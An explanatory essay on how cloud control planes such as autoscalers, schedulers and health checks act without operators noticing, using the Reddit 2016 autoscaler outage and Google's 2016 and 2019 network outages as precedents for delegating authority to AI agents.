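# Hidden cloud automation as a precedent for unnoticed delegation to AI agents

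## How control planes take decisions that operators rarely see

Cloud computing companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft run large data centers and rent out servers, storage and network connections for as long as customers need them. Both the companies and their customers leave most of the operation to software. Programs add servers when traffic rises and remove them when it falls, choose which machine runs which job, steer users away from failed machines, and delete what nobody appears to need. Usually no person reviews these decisions first. The practice spread through the industry during the 2010s, and there is now a public record of what happens when people hand operating decisions to software and lose track of having done so. That record is relevant to AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands and calling other software, because companies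 have begun to give them similar powers.

### Control plane and data plane

Engineers divide a cloud service into a data plane and a control plane. The data plane does the work for users, such as answering requests, storing files and carrying traffic. The control plane is the software that configures the data plane and changes the configuration as conditions change. Both terms come from network routers, according to *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A router's data plane moves packets of data by following rules that its control plane creates and distributes.

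A control plane carries out many steps in response to a single command. When a customer requests a new virtual server, the control plane has to find a physical machine with room, allocate a network connection, prepare a disk, generate credentials and add security rules before the server is ready.

All this makes control planes complicated, so AWS expects them to fail more often than data planes. AWS's *Static stability* describes a precaution: the data plane keeps working from its existing state if the control plane breaks. Nobody can then launch a new server, but the servers already running stay up. Engineers also say that such a system "fails static", meaning that it keeps running on its last good configuration. This protects against a control plane that stops sending instructions, but not against one that is running normally and sends a wrong instruction, because the data plane will carry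 out that instruction like any other.

### The control loop and the autoscaler

A control plane contains controllers, programs that repeatedly compare a system's actual state with a desired state and act to close the gap. The standard illustration is a thermostat, which also appears in *Controllers* from Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs across many machines. A person sets a temperature, and the thermostat repeatedly measures the room, compares the reading with the setting, and turns the heating on or off. It may go on acting on that one decision for years.

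Kubernetes runs many such loops at once, each responsible for one aspect of the system, and the result of one loop can set off another. A cluster, the group of machines that Kubernetes manages, may therefore never reach a stable state. The designers of Kubernetes accept this as long as the controllers are running and can make useful changes. This is awkward for operators, because a change in the system no longer suggests that a person did anything.

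An autoscaler is a controller that adds or removes computing capacity according to measured load. The one built into Kubernetes adjusts the number of replicas, which are identical running copies of a program. Every 15 seconds by default it applies this rule, published in Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*:

desired replicas = ceiling(current replicas × measured load / target load)

"Ceiling" means rounding up to the next whole number. Suppose six replicas are running at 80% of the processor capacity reserved for them, and the owner has set a target of 60%. Then 6 × 80 / 60 = 8, so the autoscaler starts two more. If the total work stays the same, the eight replicas will run at 60%. The autoscaler makes no change when the measured load is within 10% of the target, so at 65% it would have kept six replicas.

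The same arithmetic also removes capacity, which is the more consequential decision. At a load of 20%, the eight replicas become three. As a safeguard, the Kubernetes autoscaler uses the highest number it computed in the past five minutes, so that a brief dip does not strip a service of its servers. After that, the default policy lets it remove every replica above the owner's minimum. A service with 60 replicas and a minimum of two can drop to two in one step if the readings have stayed near zero for long enough. The formula gives the same result whether users have gone to bed or a network fault is keeping them out.

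Owners who want more caution can limit how much the autoscaler may remove in a given time. With a limit of 10% a minute, a service of 80 replicas loses eight in the first minute and eight more in the second. Owners can also disable scaling in one direction. Neither restriction applies unless someone configures it.

When some replicas send no measurements and the rest point to a reduction, the autoscaler cautiously counts the missing ones as running exactly at target. Suppose there are six replicas with a target of 60%, and four report 30% while two report nothing. Based on the four alone, the autoscaler would halve the group to three. Counting the other two at 60% raises the average to 40%, so it keeps four. The status display still shows 30%, so an operator who checks the decision against the published formula will get three replicas instead of four, even though neither the operator nor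 the autoscaler has made an error.

### Schedulers, health checks and optimizers

A scheduler is a program that decides which machine runs which job, and which jobs to stop or move. When a cluster is full and a higher-priority job arrives, the Kubernetes scheduler looks for a machine where removing lower-priority jobs would make room, and evicts them. By default, evicted jobs have 30 seconds to finish before the system kills them, according to Kubernetes' *Pod Priority and Preemption*. An application's owner can set a disruption budget, which limits how many of the application's replicas may be down at once for voluntary reasons. The scheduler tries to choose jobs it can evict without exceeding a disruption budget, but if it finds none, it evicts jobs anyway.

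A health check is an automated test whose result decides whether a server keeps receiving traffic. In an AWS Auto Scaling group, a set of servers that a controller keeps at a chosen size, the result can also decide whether the server continues to exist, because the controller terminates and replaces one that fails. Nobody has to turn the basic tests on. They need no special configuration and are always enabled, according to AWS's *About the health checks for your Auto Scaling group*. An engineer who stops a server by hand may find that the controller has put a new one in its place, a situation that AWS's *Troubleshoot unhealthy instances in Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* covers. Other owners learn of a replacement only later, to judge by the title of another help page, AWS's *Why did Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling terminate an instance?*

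An optimizer adjusts resources or settings to reduce cost, energy use or waste. It typically decides how little is enough. For example, it may reserve less memory for a job so that other jobs can use the rest, but the job can crash if it has too little. Google has used optimizers of this general kind for computing resources and cooling, with good results, and they are the main counterexample to the incidents.

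When these programs work well, few people notice what they do. They replace a failed server, for example, and users see no change. *REL11-BP02 Fail over to healthy resources*, part of AWS's reliability guidance, lists it as a mistake to repair a system automatically without telling anyone that it needed repair. The warning suggests that AWS has seen customers make this mistake, but it does not show how common the mistake is.

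### Nolan's dynamic control systems

Laura Nolan (2019), then a production engineer at Slack and previously at Google, described these arrangements as a group in *Managing Systems in an Age of Dynamic Complexity*. She began with the older practice, in which administrators set up servers by hand, bought enough for the busiest hour plus a margin, and added them to the pool one at a time. If such a system changed, either somebody had intended the change or something had broken. Small systems run this way could be very reliable, because people rarely changed them and could usually undo a change quickly.

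Manual administration stops working as the number of machines grows. Failures increase in proportion to the hardware, so a company with enough servers always has some that are broken, and manual repairs and nighttime alerts increase too. Capacity sized for the busiest hour sits idle for the rest of the day, which a large company will not pay for indefinitely. Companies therefore wrote software to do the administrators' work of setting up servers, replacing failed ones, restarting jobs and applying configuration. Nolan called the result dynamic control systems. Her March 2024 talk, *How we went from being astronauts to being mission control*, added further pressures, including the need to react faster to routine failures. Another was the wish to avoid the compliance risks of engineers touching live systems, which gives companies a reason to keep people away from those systems on purpose.

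Most dynamic control systems, in Nolan's account, have four components. The service pool is the set of servers doing the work. Signal aggregators, usually one for each zone, such as a data center or a region, collect measurements from those servers. A global controller uses the signals from all the zones to make decisions for the whole service. A local controller, which Nolan calls simply the controller, applies those decisions in its own part of the system. In a service that balances traffic between continents, the aggregators would report how busy each region is, the global controller would work out each region's share of the users, and the local controllers would apply the new shares. Smaller systems merge some of these roles into one program.

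The arrangement is popular because it can compute the best configuration for a whole network, apply it quickly, and give operators a single point at which to override a decision. But each component is software that can fail. Nolan gives the example of a carelessly designed global load balancer whose monitoring breaks in several zones at once. Acting on the bad signals, the load balancer can take the entire service down even if the servers are sound.

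Her second objection is that operators no longer make changes directly, so they understand normal operation less well and find abnormal operation harder to diagnose. She illustrated this with an example from Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, the Apollo 13 Moon mission of April 1970, on which an oxygen tank ruptured. Mission Control had detailed measurements but was confused about what had happened. The astronauts knew that they had just started an operation on a tank, felt a jolt, and saw oxygen venting into space. Nolan argued that they understood the problem mainly because they were close to the machine. Systems administrators used to be like the astronauts, she said, but were moving towards the position of Mission Control. They now operate "the systems that operate the systems", which she considers significantly harder.

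The comparison simplifies the history. NASA's *Houston, We've Had a Problem* recounts that neither the crew nor Mission Control knew the cause at first, and that everyone was inclined to blame the instruments or some passing event. The crew suspected that a meteoroid had struck the lunar module and hurried to close the hatch to it. About 14 minutes passed after the bang before the commander, James Lovell, looked out and reported escaping gas, which no instrument fault could explain. Mission Control also knew about the operation on the tanks because it had requested it. NASA's Apollo Flight Journal records that flight controller Sy Liebergot asked for all four tanks to be stirred.

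So the astronauts' advantage was narrower than Nolan made it, but it was real, because looking out of the window settled a question that the measurements had not. Cloud operators have no such window, and they may also know less than Mission Control did about what has just been done. Mission Control had ordered the particular action that came just before the accident, whereas the operator of an autoscaler has approved a rule, perhaps long ago, and may not know that it has just triggered an action.

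Most companies run several control planes, and Nolan thought it "probably impossible" to work out all the ways they might interact, even when each works correctly. She cited two Google outages, in 2016 and 2019, in which one automated system acted on another. These outages illustrate her claim but don't show how often such interactions cause harm. She concluded only that the industry did not yet have enough experience to run these systems as reliably as a single hand-managed server.

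The software engineer Duncan, however, argues in *In Praise of Control Planes* that a system without a control plane still has decisions made in it, by accident, by convention or by whoever is awake, and that these are harder to see and audit than a coordinator's decisions. He reports that at one point roughly 40% of the incidents where he worked set off no alert. A control plane at least gives people one place to look. Duncan concedes that it also puts a layer between people and what is happening, so that in an outage they must understand both the real system and the control plane's record of it, and find where the two differ. His argument is a reason not to return to manual work, but it leaves open whether people actually look at what the control plane records.

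### Unnoticed delegation

Nolan took up that point in *Laura Nolan and Control Pain*, a podcast interview from the VOID, which maintains a public collection of reports on software incidents. Drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's paper "Ironies of Automation", she said it can be hard to tell what automation has recently done, what it will do next, and why. Records usually exist, but someone has to dig for them, and few companies build a good status screen. Often one engineer writes the tool to meet an immediate need, without thinking of the colleague who will have to work with it three years later.

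Delegated authority is power that people have given a program, on purpose or by default, to take consequential actions. Unnoticed delegation is delegated authority whose existence, reach or current state is unknown to the people responsible for it. In 2024, a deletion date that nobody knew existed came due for the Australian pension fund UniSuper. In Google's 2019 outage, the unknown was the reach of an automated shutdown, which extended to the wrong places. At Reddit in 2016, it was the current state of an autoscaler, which came back on after staff had switched it off.

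The definition excludes some decisions that nobody watches. A team that sets a minimum and a maximum for its autoscaler, knows that it is running and knows how to stop it has delegated knowingly, even if no one ever looks at a scaling decision. Delegation can still go unnoticed when the behavior is documented. Kubernetes and AWS publish every default described above, but the person on duty may never have heard of a default that has been public for years.

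Answering five questions clarifies what the situation was in a given case. The scheduler that evicts lower-priority jobs is the easiest example to follow.

1. Who granted the authority? In Kubernetes a new priority class, the label that gives jobs their rank, carries the power to evict unless its creator turns that power off. An administrator can therefore grant it by leaving a field blank. The owners of the jobs that it evicts need not have agreed to anything.
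2. How far did it reach? It reaches any job of lower priority, including jobs with a disruption budget. Where an administrator has set no other default, a job whose owner never chose a priority ranks at zero.
3. Did people know that it was active? An owner who had set a disruption budget could easily believe that the budget was binding.
4. How did they learn what it had done? Kubernetes records an event for each evicted job, so the information is there afterwards for anyone who looks.
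5. How did they take it back? An administrator can create priority classes that do not evict. A job's owner who switches to such a class gains no protection, because jobs in it remain open to eviction by others.

For the incidents, most of the answers have to come from postmortems, which are written accounts of an incident, its causes and the changes made afterwards. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes the usual blameless form, in which the writers assume that everyone acted in good faith on the information they had, and ask why that information was incomplete or wrong. This form suits the third question well but the first less well, because it avoids singling out the individual or team that made the decision.

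The company at fault usually writes the public postmortem. Adaptive Capacity Labs' *What makes public posts about incidents different from analysis write-ups* (2021) explains that companies publish these accounts mainly to restore customers' confidence, that they choose which incidents to write about, and that staff from public relations or legal departments often write, edit or approve the text. The accounts very rarely link to earlier incidents at the same company, and they can be mostly about the technical mechanism, with little on what the engineers found confusing at the time. A public postmortem is therefore a better source for what the software did than for what people knew. If it leaves out what people knew, that omission is weak evidence either way.

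## Reddit, 2016: an autoscaler that was switched off and came back on

Reddit went down for about 90 minutes on August 11, 2016, and was slow for roughly another 90. Its engineers had switched off their autoscaler before some maintenance. Another program switched it back on partway through, and the autoscaler shut down a large share of the site's healthy servers. Reddit posted an explanation within five days. Neil Williams, who led Reddit's infrastructure development team, gave a fuller account in a late 2017 conference talk, *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*. He described what the engineers had planned as well as what the software did.

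### The autoscaler's normal work

Reddit's traffic at night was about half its daytime level. The autoscaler read load measurements from the load balancers, the machines that distribute incoming requests, and changed the number of servers Reddit requested from AWS. Reddit left terminating servers to AWS's Auto Scaling groups.

The autoscaler also used ZooKeeper, a store for small pieces of data that many programs share, to track which servers were alive. A background program on each server, called an agent, registered the server in ZooKeeper, and the autoscaler treated any server without a registration as unhealthy. Williams called this "a rudimentary health check". It confirmed that a server had registered, but not that the server could answer a user's request.

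Reddit had put its cache servers under the same system. A cache keeps copies of frequently requested data in memory so that the database doesn't have to look them up each time. The autoscaler never adjusted the number of caches to match traffic. Reddit included them only so that the autoscaler would replace any that failed, but this also allowed it to terminate them.

### The migration and the outage

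During 2016 Reddit was moving its servers from EC2-Classic, an older shared network at AWS, to a private network with better security. The ZooKeeper cluster that the autoscaler used was the last component to move. The engineers' plan, as Williams described it, went as follows:

1. Start a new ZooKeeper cluster in the private network.
2. Stop the autoscaler so that it cannot interfere.
3. Point the agent on every server to the new cluster.
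4. Point the autoscaler to the new cluster.
5. Restart and resume normal operation.

The autoscaler had to be off because it would keep reading the old cluster until the fourth step. Servers whose agents already reported to the new cluster would be missing from the old one, and a running autoscaler would treat them as dead.

The engineers had redirected about a third of the agents when about a third of Reddit's servers disappeared. Puppet, a tool that keeps machines in their recorded configuration, had just made its half-hourly run on the autoscaler's server and restarted the autoscaler. The autoscaler read the old cluster, found that the servers the engineers had successfully moved were missing, and terminated them. *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*, an incident database entry with the same title as Reddit's own post, quotes the company as saying that the terminations took 16 seconds.

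According to Williams, the application servers, which run the website's code, were relatively easy to replace because the autoscaler would start new ones. The caches were harder to recover because their replacements started empty. Requests that the caches would normally have answered went to the PostgreSQL databases, which could not handle the load. After the site came back, it remained slow until the caches had filled again.

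About an hour into the outage, Reddit's status account told users that the site "had a slight issue with a routine software upgrade" (TNW, *Reddit is down so expect a population boom in about 9 months*, 2016). This was accurate about the upgrade but left out the autoscaler. The Register (2016) later wrote that the package management system had switched ZooKeeper back on, when it had in fact switched on the autoscaler. The mistake hides the cause of the outage, because a running ZooKeeper cluster does not terminate anything.

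### Why both programs behaved as designed

By default, Puppet compares a machine with its recorded configuration every 30 minutes and corrects any difference, according to Puppet's documentation. Companies want this because changes made by hand accumulate across many servers until nobody knows how any one of them is set up. It can also restart a program that crashes when nobody is awake to do it. But a program that an engineer has stopped for maintenance can look the same as one that has crashed, because in both cases the configuration lists the program as running when it isn't.

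The autoscaler would therefore stay off only until the next run, a limit the engineers had overlooked. With a run every half hour, a program stopped at a random moment stays off for 15 minutes on average and 30 at most. A shorter migration might have finished before the autoscaler restarted, and the team might never have learned of the problem.

The autoscaler was also working as designed, which included replacing dead servers. A missing registration was normally a reasonable sign that a server had died. During the migration, however, registrations were missing because the servers' agents were reporting somewhere else, and the autoscaler had no information to distinguish those servers from dead ones.

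The autoscaler could still have had a check on the total number of servers that appeared to have failed. A few servers fail on any given day, but a third of them failing at once is much less likely than a fault in the measurements. An engineer looking at those readings would probably have suspected the readings first. Reddit had not built in such a check, so the fact that the autoscaler behaved as intended does little to justify its design.

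Reddit's engineers could have predicted this interaction, which involved two programs, one of them running on a fixed schedule. The outage therefore fits only loosely with Nolan's view that operators probably cannot work out every interaction between control planes. Williams recalled that it took the team "a moment to realize why", after which "we all face palmed". That reaction suggests that the team understood both programs well enough but did not think of Puppet when planning to stop the autoscaler.

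### An off switch that another program can reverse

The five questions have fairly clear answers here. Reddit granted the authority itself, since it ran both the autoscaler and the Puppet configuration that restarted it. The autoscaler could terminate application servers and caches, with no effective limit on how many at once. The engineers knew this and took it seriously enough to switch the autoscaler off beforehand, but they wrongly believed it was still off. They learned that it was running again when the servers vanished, and 16 seconds left them no time to stop it.

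The last question, how the engineers took back authority, is the most instructive because they believed they already had. They had stopped the autoscaler on its own server but had not changed Puppet's configuration, which specified that it should be running. Puppet was allowed to overwrite anything on the server that didn't match its configuration, so the engineers had in effect paused the autoscaler only until Puppet's next run.

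There were several ways to make the stop last. The most direct was to change the record so that Puppet itself would keep the autoscaler off. Another was to suspend Puppet on that server. Puppet has a command for this, which its documentation recommends for maintenance windows, among other occasions. The command also lets an engineer record the reason in a message. While Puppet is suspended, however, the server receives no other configuration changes from it, and somebody has to remember to turn Puppet back on.

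Williams suggested the cruder method of also putting an exit command at the top of the autoscaler's script, so that the program would quit immediately if Puppet restarted it. This might not work if Puppet also maintained the script's contents, because it could then remove the exit command. Williams's broader point was that a dangerous program should have several independent safeguards, so that no single failure can set it off.

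The outage can also be blamed on the manual change. O'Reilly's *Force Multiplier*, an extract from a book by the software engineer Michael Nygard, describes "a conflict between deliberate, manual changes and their automation platform". If a company treats Puppet's record as authoritative, its engineers should make every change there, and on this view Puppet was right to undo one made elsewhere. That rule is sound for planned work such as this migration, but it is harder to follow in an emergency, when an engineer who needs to stop a program immediately may not have time to edit a configuration, get it approved and wait for it to take effect. A company that adopts the rule therefore still needs a fast way to stop a program that its other software won't override.

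Newer tools have the same problem. Argo CD keeps applications on Kubernetes in line with a configuration stored in Git, a system that records every version of a set of files. Its optional self-heal setting reverses changes that people make directly to the running system. Even with self-heal off, those changes may be lost if an application draws its configuration from several sources, because a change in one source can trigger an automatic update. Argo CD's public documentation clearly warns of this and advises owners of such applications to consider disabling automatic updates altogether. An engineer who hasn't read the warning might turn off only self-heal and expect manual changes to last.

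### Reddit's remedies

Williams drew three lessons from the outage. Programs should check whether a destructive action is plausible before taking it, and an autoscaler about to terminate a large percentage of the servers should stop. The migration should have had extra layers of defense and a checklist that colleagues had reviewed. Caches, which lose their contents when they are replaced, should probably not be under the same autoscaler as servers that hold no data.

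At the time of the talk, Reddit was building a second version of the autoscaler that would not act on large numbers of servers at once. The new version would also check whether the service on a machine was working, using information from the system that Reddit's programs use to find one another. The old health check covered only the machine itself.

The better health test might not have prevented the 2016 outage, since an autoscaler reading an out-of-date source would still have reached the wrong conclusion. The cap would have helped whatever caused the error. Only the checklist is aimed at the engineers' mistaken belief that the autoscaler was off, and it works only if a reviewer remembers something the planners missed.

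### Nygard's governor

Nygard (2018) made the Reddit outage a teaching example in *Release It!, 2nd Edition*, a book on designing software that survives real use. He compares automation to a lever because it lets administrators make large changes with little effort, which also makes their mistakes larger. He saw a close resemblance to an outage at Amazon, where a tool removed too much capacity too quickly. Educative's *Automation Goes Really Fast*, a course based on the book, quotes Amazon's remedy, which was to slow the tool down and stop it from taking any subsystem below its minimum capacity.

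Nygard's retelling overstates the damage at Reddit, though his argument does not depend on the overstatement. DevPath's *Governor*, another course version of his text, says the autoscaler shut down nearly every machine. Williams's figure of about a third is more credible, because he worked at Reddit and because it matches the share of agents that the engineers had redirected.

Nygard argues that automation has no judgment and works quickly, so by the time a person notices a problem, they can only recover from it. Requiring a person to approve every action would give up most of the benefit of automating. His compromise is a software governor, named after the device that kept a steam engine from running fast enough to tear itself apart. It lets a program act without approval but limits how fast it can do dangerous things, so that people have time to step in.

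It has to keep a record of what the program has done recently. Otherwise a long series of small, individually acceptable removals could pass. It should also resist unsafe actions more than safe ones. Nygard counts shutting down servers, deleting data and blocking users' network addresses as unsafe.

Which direction is unsafe can depend on whether the owner is more worried about losing the service by shutting servers down or overspending by starting too many. Nygard gives the example of a program that keeps adding servers to finish a batch of work before a deadline, misses the deadline anyway and leaves the company with an enormous bill. He therefore proposes letting the program act quickly within a normal range and slowing it more the further it goes outside that range in either direction. For example, an autoscaler heading for two thousand servers should slow down if the company can afford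 only a thousand.

Educative's *Controls and Safeguards*, a companion lesson that borrows from US government safety advice on industrial robots, adds that a program should ask for confirmation when something looks abnormal. By that standard, a third of all servers going missing at once should have triggered a request for confirmation.

The governor can also slow a necessary response, because some emergencies call for fast action in the direction that Nygard labels unsafe. A site under attack may need to block thousands of addresses at once, and a governor set for ordinary days would slow the blocking. Someone has to choose the limits in advance and be able to lift them.

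A governor also doesn't keep a program switched off. At Reddit, Puppet would still have restarted the autoscaler, and the engineers would still have believed that it was stopped. Nygard's solution is to connect the governor to monitoring, so that it alerts people and lets them see what the program is doing. Without the alert, a governed autoscaler could have kept terminating the migrated servers, a few at a time, while the engineers continued redirecting agents, which gave it more servers to terminate.

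## Google's network, 2016 and 2019: a lost warning and a shutdown in the wrong places

On April 11, 2016, Google's Compute Engine, a service for renting virtual servers, lost its incoming internet traffic for 18 minutes. Google already limited how fast its network software could spread a change. The software tested each change at one site and then applied it to the others in stages. That day the test found a serious fault, but the result never reached the program running the rollout, and the change went to every site.

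On June 2, 2019, Google's maintenance software shut down the programs that control its network at several sites, although the maintenance was for only one of them. Engineers received an alert within about two minutes, but full service took more than four hours to return.

### The 2016 change and its safeguards

Google groups Compute Engine's internet addresses into blocks. Its sites announce these blocks to the rest of the internet through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If no site announces a block, traffic from outside has no route to it.

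According to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine Incident #16007* (2016), engineers removed an unused block from the network configuration at 14:50 Pacific time and told their automated systems to distribute the new version. They had made similar changes before without trouble. This time, the management software detected a mismatch because the removal had reached one configuration file but not yet a second. The software should have kept the existing configuration, but a bug caused it to delete every Compute Engine block from the new one and begin distributing that version.

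The two remaining safeguards were a trial at one site, called a canary, and a staged rollout to the other sites. In the trial, the site receives the new configuration and software checks that it still works. The trial correctly identified the configuration as unsafe, but another bug kept that result from reaching the rollout program, which treated the configuration as valid and continued.

A rollout program can be built to continue unless it receives a failure report, or to continue only after it receives a pass. If a message is lost, the first design continues the rollout and the second stops it. Google's program behaved like the first, though the incident report doesn't include enough detail about the bug to confirm that it was built that way. With the second design, however, every communication fault between the two programs halts a rollout until somebody restarts it.

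The automated trial had given the right result, but nobody knew about it. The result was also meant for another program, and Google Cloud mentions no alert to a person at that stage. The first alarm that engineers did receive came from a different monitoring system, more than three hours after the change.

Later that year, *Canaries in the Network* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) analyzed a further weakness of trials in networks. An ordinary application can keep users of the old and new versions apart, but the parts of a network have to exchange routing information, or one part may keep sending traffic toward a link that has failed in the other. That exchange can also spread a fault from the new part to the old one. Zhuo and colleagues proved that common data center layouts cannot fully isolate the two parts and still guarantee a working route wherever a path exists. Google's trial did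 not run into this limit, because it caught the fault at one site. The outage better fits another of their warnings, that the rollout code may itself contain undiscovered faults.

### Why the probes kept succeeding

Google announces the same address blocks from several sites, an arrangement called anycast. A user's traffic normally goes to the nearest site, and if that site stops announcing the block, the traffic goes to the next nearest. This hides many small failures from users every week. During the rollout, it also hid the fact that one site after another had stopped announcing the blocks.

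Operators often check a service by sending it a test request, or probe, from outside. If each server has its own address, a failed probe identifies a failed server. With a shared address, the network chooses which site answers, as the Google engineer Murali Suriar explained in a conference talk (Suriar (2017), in *Why you shouldn't believe in magic*). Suppose 20 sites share an address and 19 drop out. The twentieth still answers every probe, so the results look normal. Probes start failing only when the last site drops out, and then they all fail.

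A staged rollout works only if damage at the first few sites is visible before the change reaches the rest. Here rerouting removed the visible damage at each stage. Nolan pointed out that the rollout process therefore received no signal of its effect on Compute Engine. She suggested that the BGP announcements could count as a third control system, alongside the programs for configuration and trials.

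Suriar quoted Benjamin Treynor Sloss, the Google vice president who had signed the incident report: "N+K redundancy isn't helpful if you don't notice K decreasing." N is the number of sites a service needs, and K is the number of spares. One way to notice a drop in K is to have each server identify itself when it answers a probe, so the monitoring system can track which sites still reply.

There were two indirect signs of trouble. At 18:14 a virtual private network (VPN) service in one Asian region stopped working. Fewer sites announced its addresses, so it was the first to run out of sites. Connections to Compute Engine also slowed as users' traffic traveled to more distant sites. Engineers began to investigate but took the VPN failure for a local problem, and Google's public status page still described it as one at 19:00.

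The last site received the faulty configuration at 19:07, 53 minutes after the VPN failed. Within two minutes, more than 95% of incoming traffic was gone, and the engineers could see from dozens of alerts how large the problem was. They reversed the most recent network changes without waiting to find the cause, which ended the outage at 19:27. They found the cause by seven the next morning.

Google's engineers had started the rollout themselves and could undo it, which put them in a better position than Reddit's engineers, but they didn't know what it was doing. If someone had connected the VPN failure with the rollout soon after 18:14, the same reversal would probably have finished before the last site dropped out.

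By the following evening Google had planned 14 engineering changes. It promised to monitor directly for a loss of capacity or redundancy, even while a service still worked. It would also compare the announced blocks before and after each change, and check that every configuration contained certain Cloud blocks. These last two checks would catch a configuration missing all the blocks even if a trial's result got lost again. None of the immediate steps Google listed would send a failed trial's result to a person.

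The same pattern can occur inside one data center. *Orion* (Ferguson, Gribble and colleagues, 2021) describes Google's software for controlling its data center networks and the private network between them. For safety, Google had divided control of the routes across a data center among four domains, each responsible for a quarter of the capacity. A faulty configuration made one domain delete all its forwarding rules, the instructions that tell switches where to send traffic. High-priority traffic needed less than a quarter of the total capacity, so it kept flowing, and the rollout proceeded to the other domains. The rollout software flagged a loss only after all four had received the configuration. Google then changed the procedure so that a rollout continues only after confirmation that the previous domain's update has succeeded, and no longer treats the absence of lost high-priority traffic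 as proof of success.

### Maintenance at one site, a shutdown at several

Google divides the machines at each location into logical clusters, each with its own management software that schedules jobs. The programs that control the network run as jobs in some of these clusters. Each location uses several instances of the management software to run these programs, so the failure of any one should not reduce network capacity.

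Other software automates maintenance, such as work on the power supply. Every job has a label that determines what happens to it during maintenance. The cluster software usually either moves the job to another machine or stops it and restarts it later. Maintenance is common across Google but rare at any single location, so a wrong label can go unnoticed for a long time.

Google Cloud (2019) traced the June outage to two wrong settings and a bug:

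- The network control jobs in the affected regions had labels that told the cluster software to stop them during maintenance. This did no harm as long as maintenance never included their clusters.
- Those clusters were eligible for one rare type of maintenance. This would have been harmless if the jobs in them had been set to move, or to refuse the request.
- The maintenance software had a bug that let it stop several independent clusters at once, even in different locations. With correct settings, it would have found no network control jobs to stop.

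Google called the two settings "normally-benign". Without the bug, the network should have survived both together, because the remaining clusters at each location would have kept it under control.

The maintenance began at one location at 11:45. The software listed the jobs to stop there, including the clusters that ran network control jobs. Those clusters also ran control jobs for other locations, so when the software stopped each cluster as a whole, the other locations lost their network control too.

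Google's engineers had tried to prevent a failure of this size by placing the control programs physically close to the switches they managed, so that a local fault would stay local. But Ferguson and colleagues reported in their conference slides that the programs' "virtual job management grouping was shared". An engineer looking at where the programs ran would have seen separate sites, but the cluster software treated them as one group. *CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how Google regulates changes to its networks, concluded from this failure that engineers must trace every dependency, including indirect ones. Google had separated the control programs, their servers and the switches, but had left the job scheduler out of the analysis.

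Google had deliberately given the maintenance software the power to stop jobs, but nobody appears to have decided that work at one site could stop network control in several regions. That was possible because of a combination of two settings, a grouping of jobs, and a bug. None of Google's accounts identifies a person or team that knew about all of them. Nolan counted at least two other control planes that the maintenance software had acted on, those for the network and the clusters.

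### What fail static bought, and why it ran out

The network was able to fail static, so its switches kept forwarding traffic after the control programs stopped. Google Cloud said this lasted "several minutes". It also said users were first affected between 11:47 and 11:49, which implies that the switches kept traffic flowing for two to four minutes. By the time the first alert went out, this protection had ended or was about to end.

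It ran out because of how BGP detects failures. Neighboring routers regularly send each other messages to show that they are working. After three missed messages, a router assumes that its neighbor has failed and withdraws the routes through it. In a traditional router, the same machine sends these messages and forwards the traffic, so silence is reasonable evidence of a failure. Google had moved the control software to separate servers. When the maintenance software stopped the control software, the messages ceased and neighboring routers withdrew routes through equipment that still worked. Most of the lost capacity was physically intact, and Ferguson and colleagues noted in their slides that forwarding was "generally not disrupted".

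Google had a better rule for this situation inside its data centers. If Orion loses contact with a few switches, it sends traffic around them. If it loses contact with so many that avoiding them would seriously reduce capacity, it leaves the traffic where it is, because a broken control connection is then more likely than the failure of all those switches. Ferguson and colleagues report that Orion does this fairly often and that it is almost always the right response. Reddit's autoscaler had no check of this kind. A BGP router, for its part, monitors only its own neighbors, so it cannot detect whether a lost connection is part of a wider pattern.

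Treynor Sloss (2019), in *An update on Sunday's service disruption*, wrote the next day that the affected regions had stopped using more than half of their network capacity. The remaining capacity couldn't carry all the traffic, so Google's systems dropped large transfers that could tolerate delay to protect smaller, urgent ones. As a result, Google Search slowed only briefly, while YouTube lost 2.5% of its views for an hour and traffic to Google's file storage service fell by 30%. About 1% of active Gmail users, or millions of people, had problems.

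Customers could not reach their servers at all in the four worst-hit regions, which were in Virginia, Los Angeles, Montreal and São Paulo. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, measured a complete loss of traffic to one service in Los Angeles for three and a half hours.

Fail static can also fall short in a smaller outage. On October 22, 2019, another Google network control plane failed, this time in a single zone in the western United States. Existing servers should have been unaffected, but Google Cloud (2019) reported that about a fifth of those in the zone lost all their traffic for two and a half hours. For networks that span long distances, Krentsel, Saran and colleagues have instead proposed running the control software inside the routers again. Control and forwarding would then fail together, and the network would no longer depend on outside servers for control.

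### Repairing a network through the same network

Google Cloud gave the following times for the June outage, all in Pacific time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:45 | Maintenance begins and the software stops the network control jobs |
| 11:47–11:49 | Users begin to feel the effects |
| 13:01 | Engineers have found the cause and halt the maintenance software |
| 14:03 | A rebuilt configuration starts to go out |
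| 15:19 | Network capacity starts to return |
| 16:10 | Full service resumes |

The minutes are approximate. A heading in the same report gives 15:40 as the end of the incident, and the report dates some packet loss to 11:38, before the maintenance began. Treynor Sloss had earlier given a slightly different account, in which engineers detected the problem within seconds. He attributed the outage to a configuration change that reached too many servers and did not mention the maintenance software.

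Engineers knew almost immediately that something was wrong, but they needed more than an hour to find the cause and stop the software. They could hardly use their diagnostic tools, which ran over the congested network and competed with customers' traffic for the remaining capacity. Under Google's backup plans, some engineers traveled to secure facilities built to withstand the worst disasters, and the company lowered the priority of less important traffic to free capacity. Both measures helped but took time. In 2016, by contrast, the engineers' tools had worked but the signs were misleading.

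The congestion also made it hard to tell who was affected. According to ThousandEyes, Google's first public notice, at 12:25, mentioned only Compute Engine. At 12:53 Google connected the trouble to the network more broadly, but it didn't tell customers about high congestion in the eastern United States until 13:36.

Reversing the change had ended the 2016 outage, but halting the maintenance software did not end the one in 2019, because every copy of the network control programs in several locations had stopped and configuration data had been lost with them. Engineers had to rebuild the data and distribute it across a network that was still congested. Full service returned more than three hours after the software was halted.

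The design of Orion helps explain how such a loss could happen. Its central database keeps the state of the network in memory, with several copies in case one fails. Google did not require the database to survive losing every copy, because the software could reconstruct the contents from the switches and other sources. Google had a good reason not to use its ordinary storage services, because they need a working network and the network would then need them to start. Reconstruction is a reasonable plan for one location, but in June 2019 Google had to do it for several at once.

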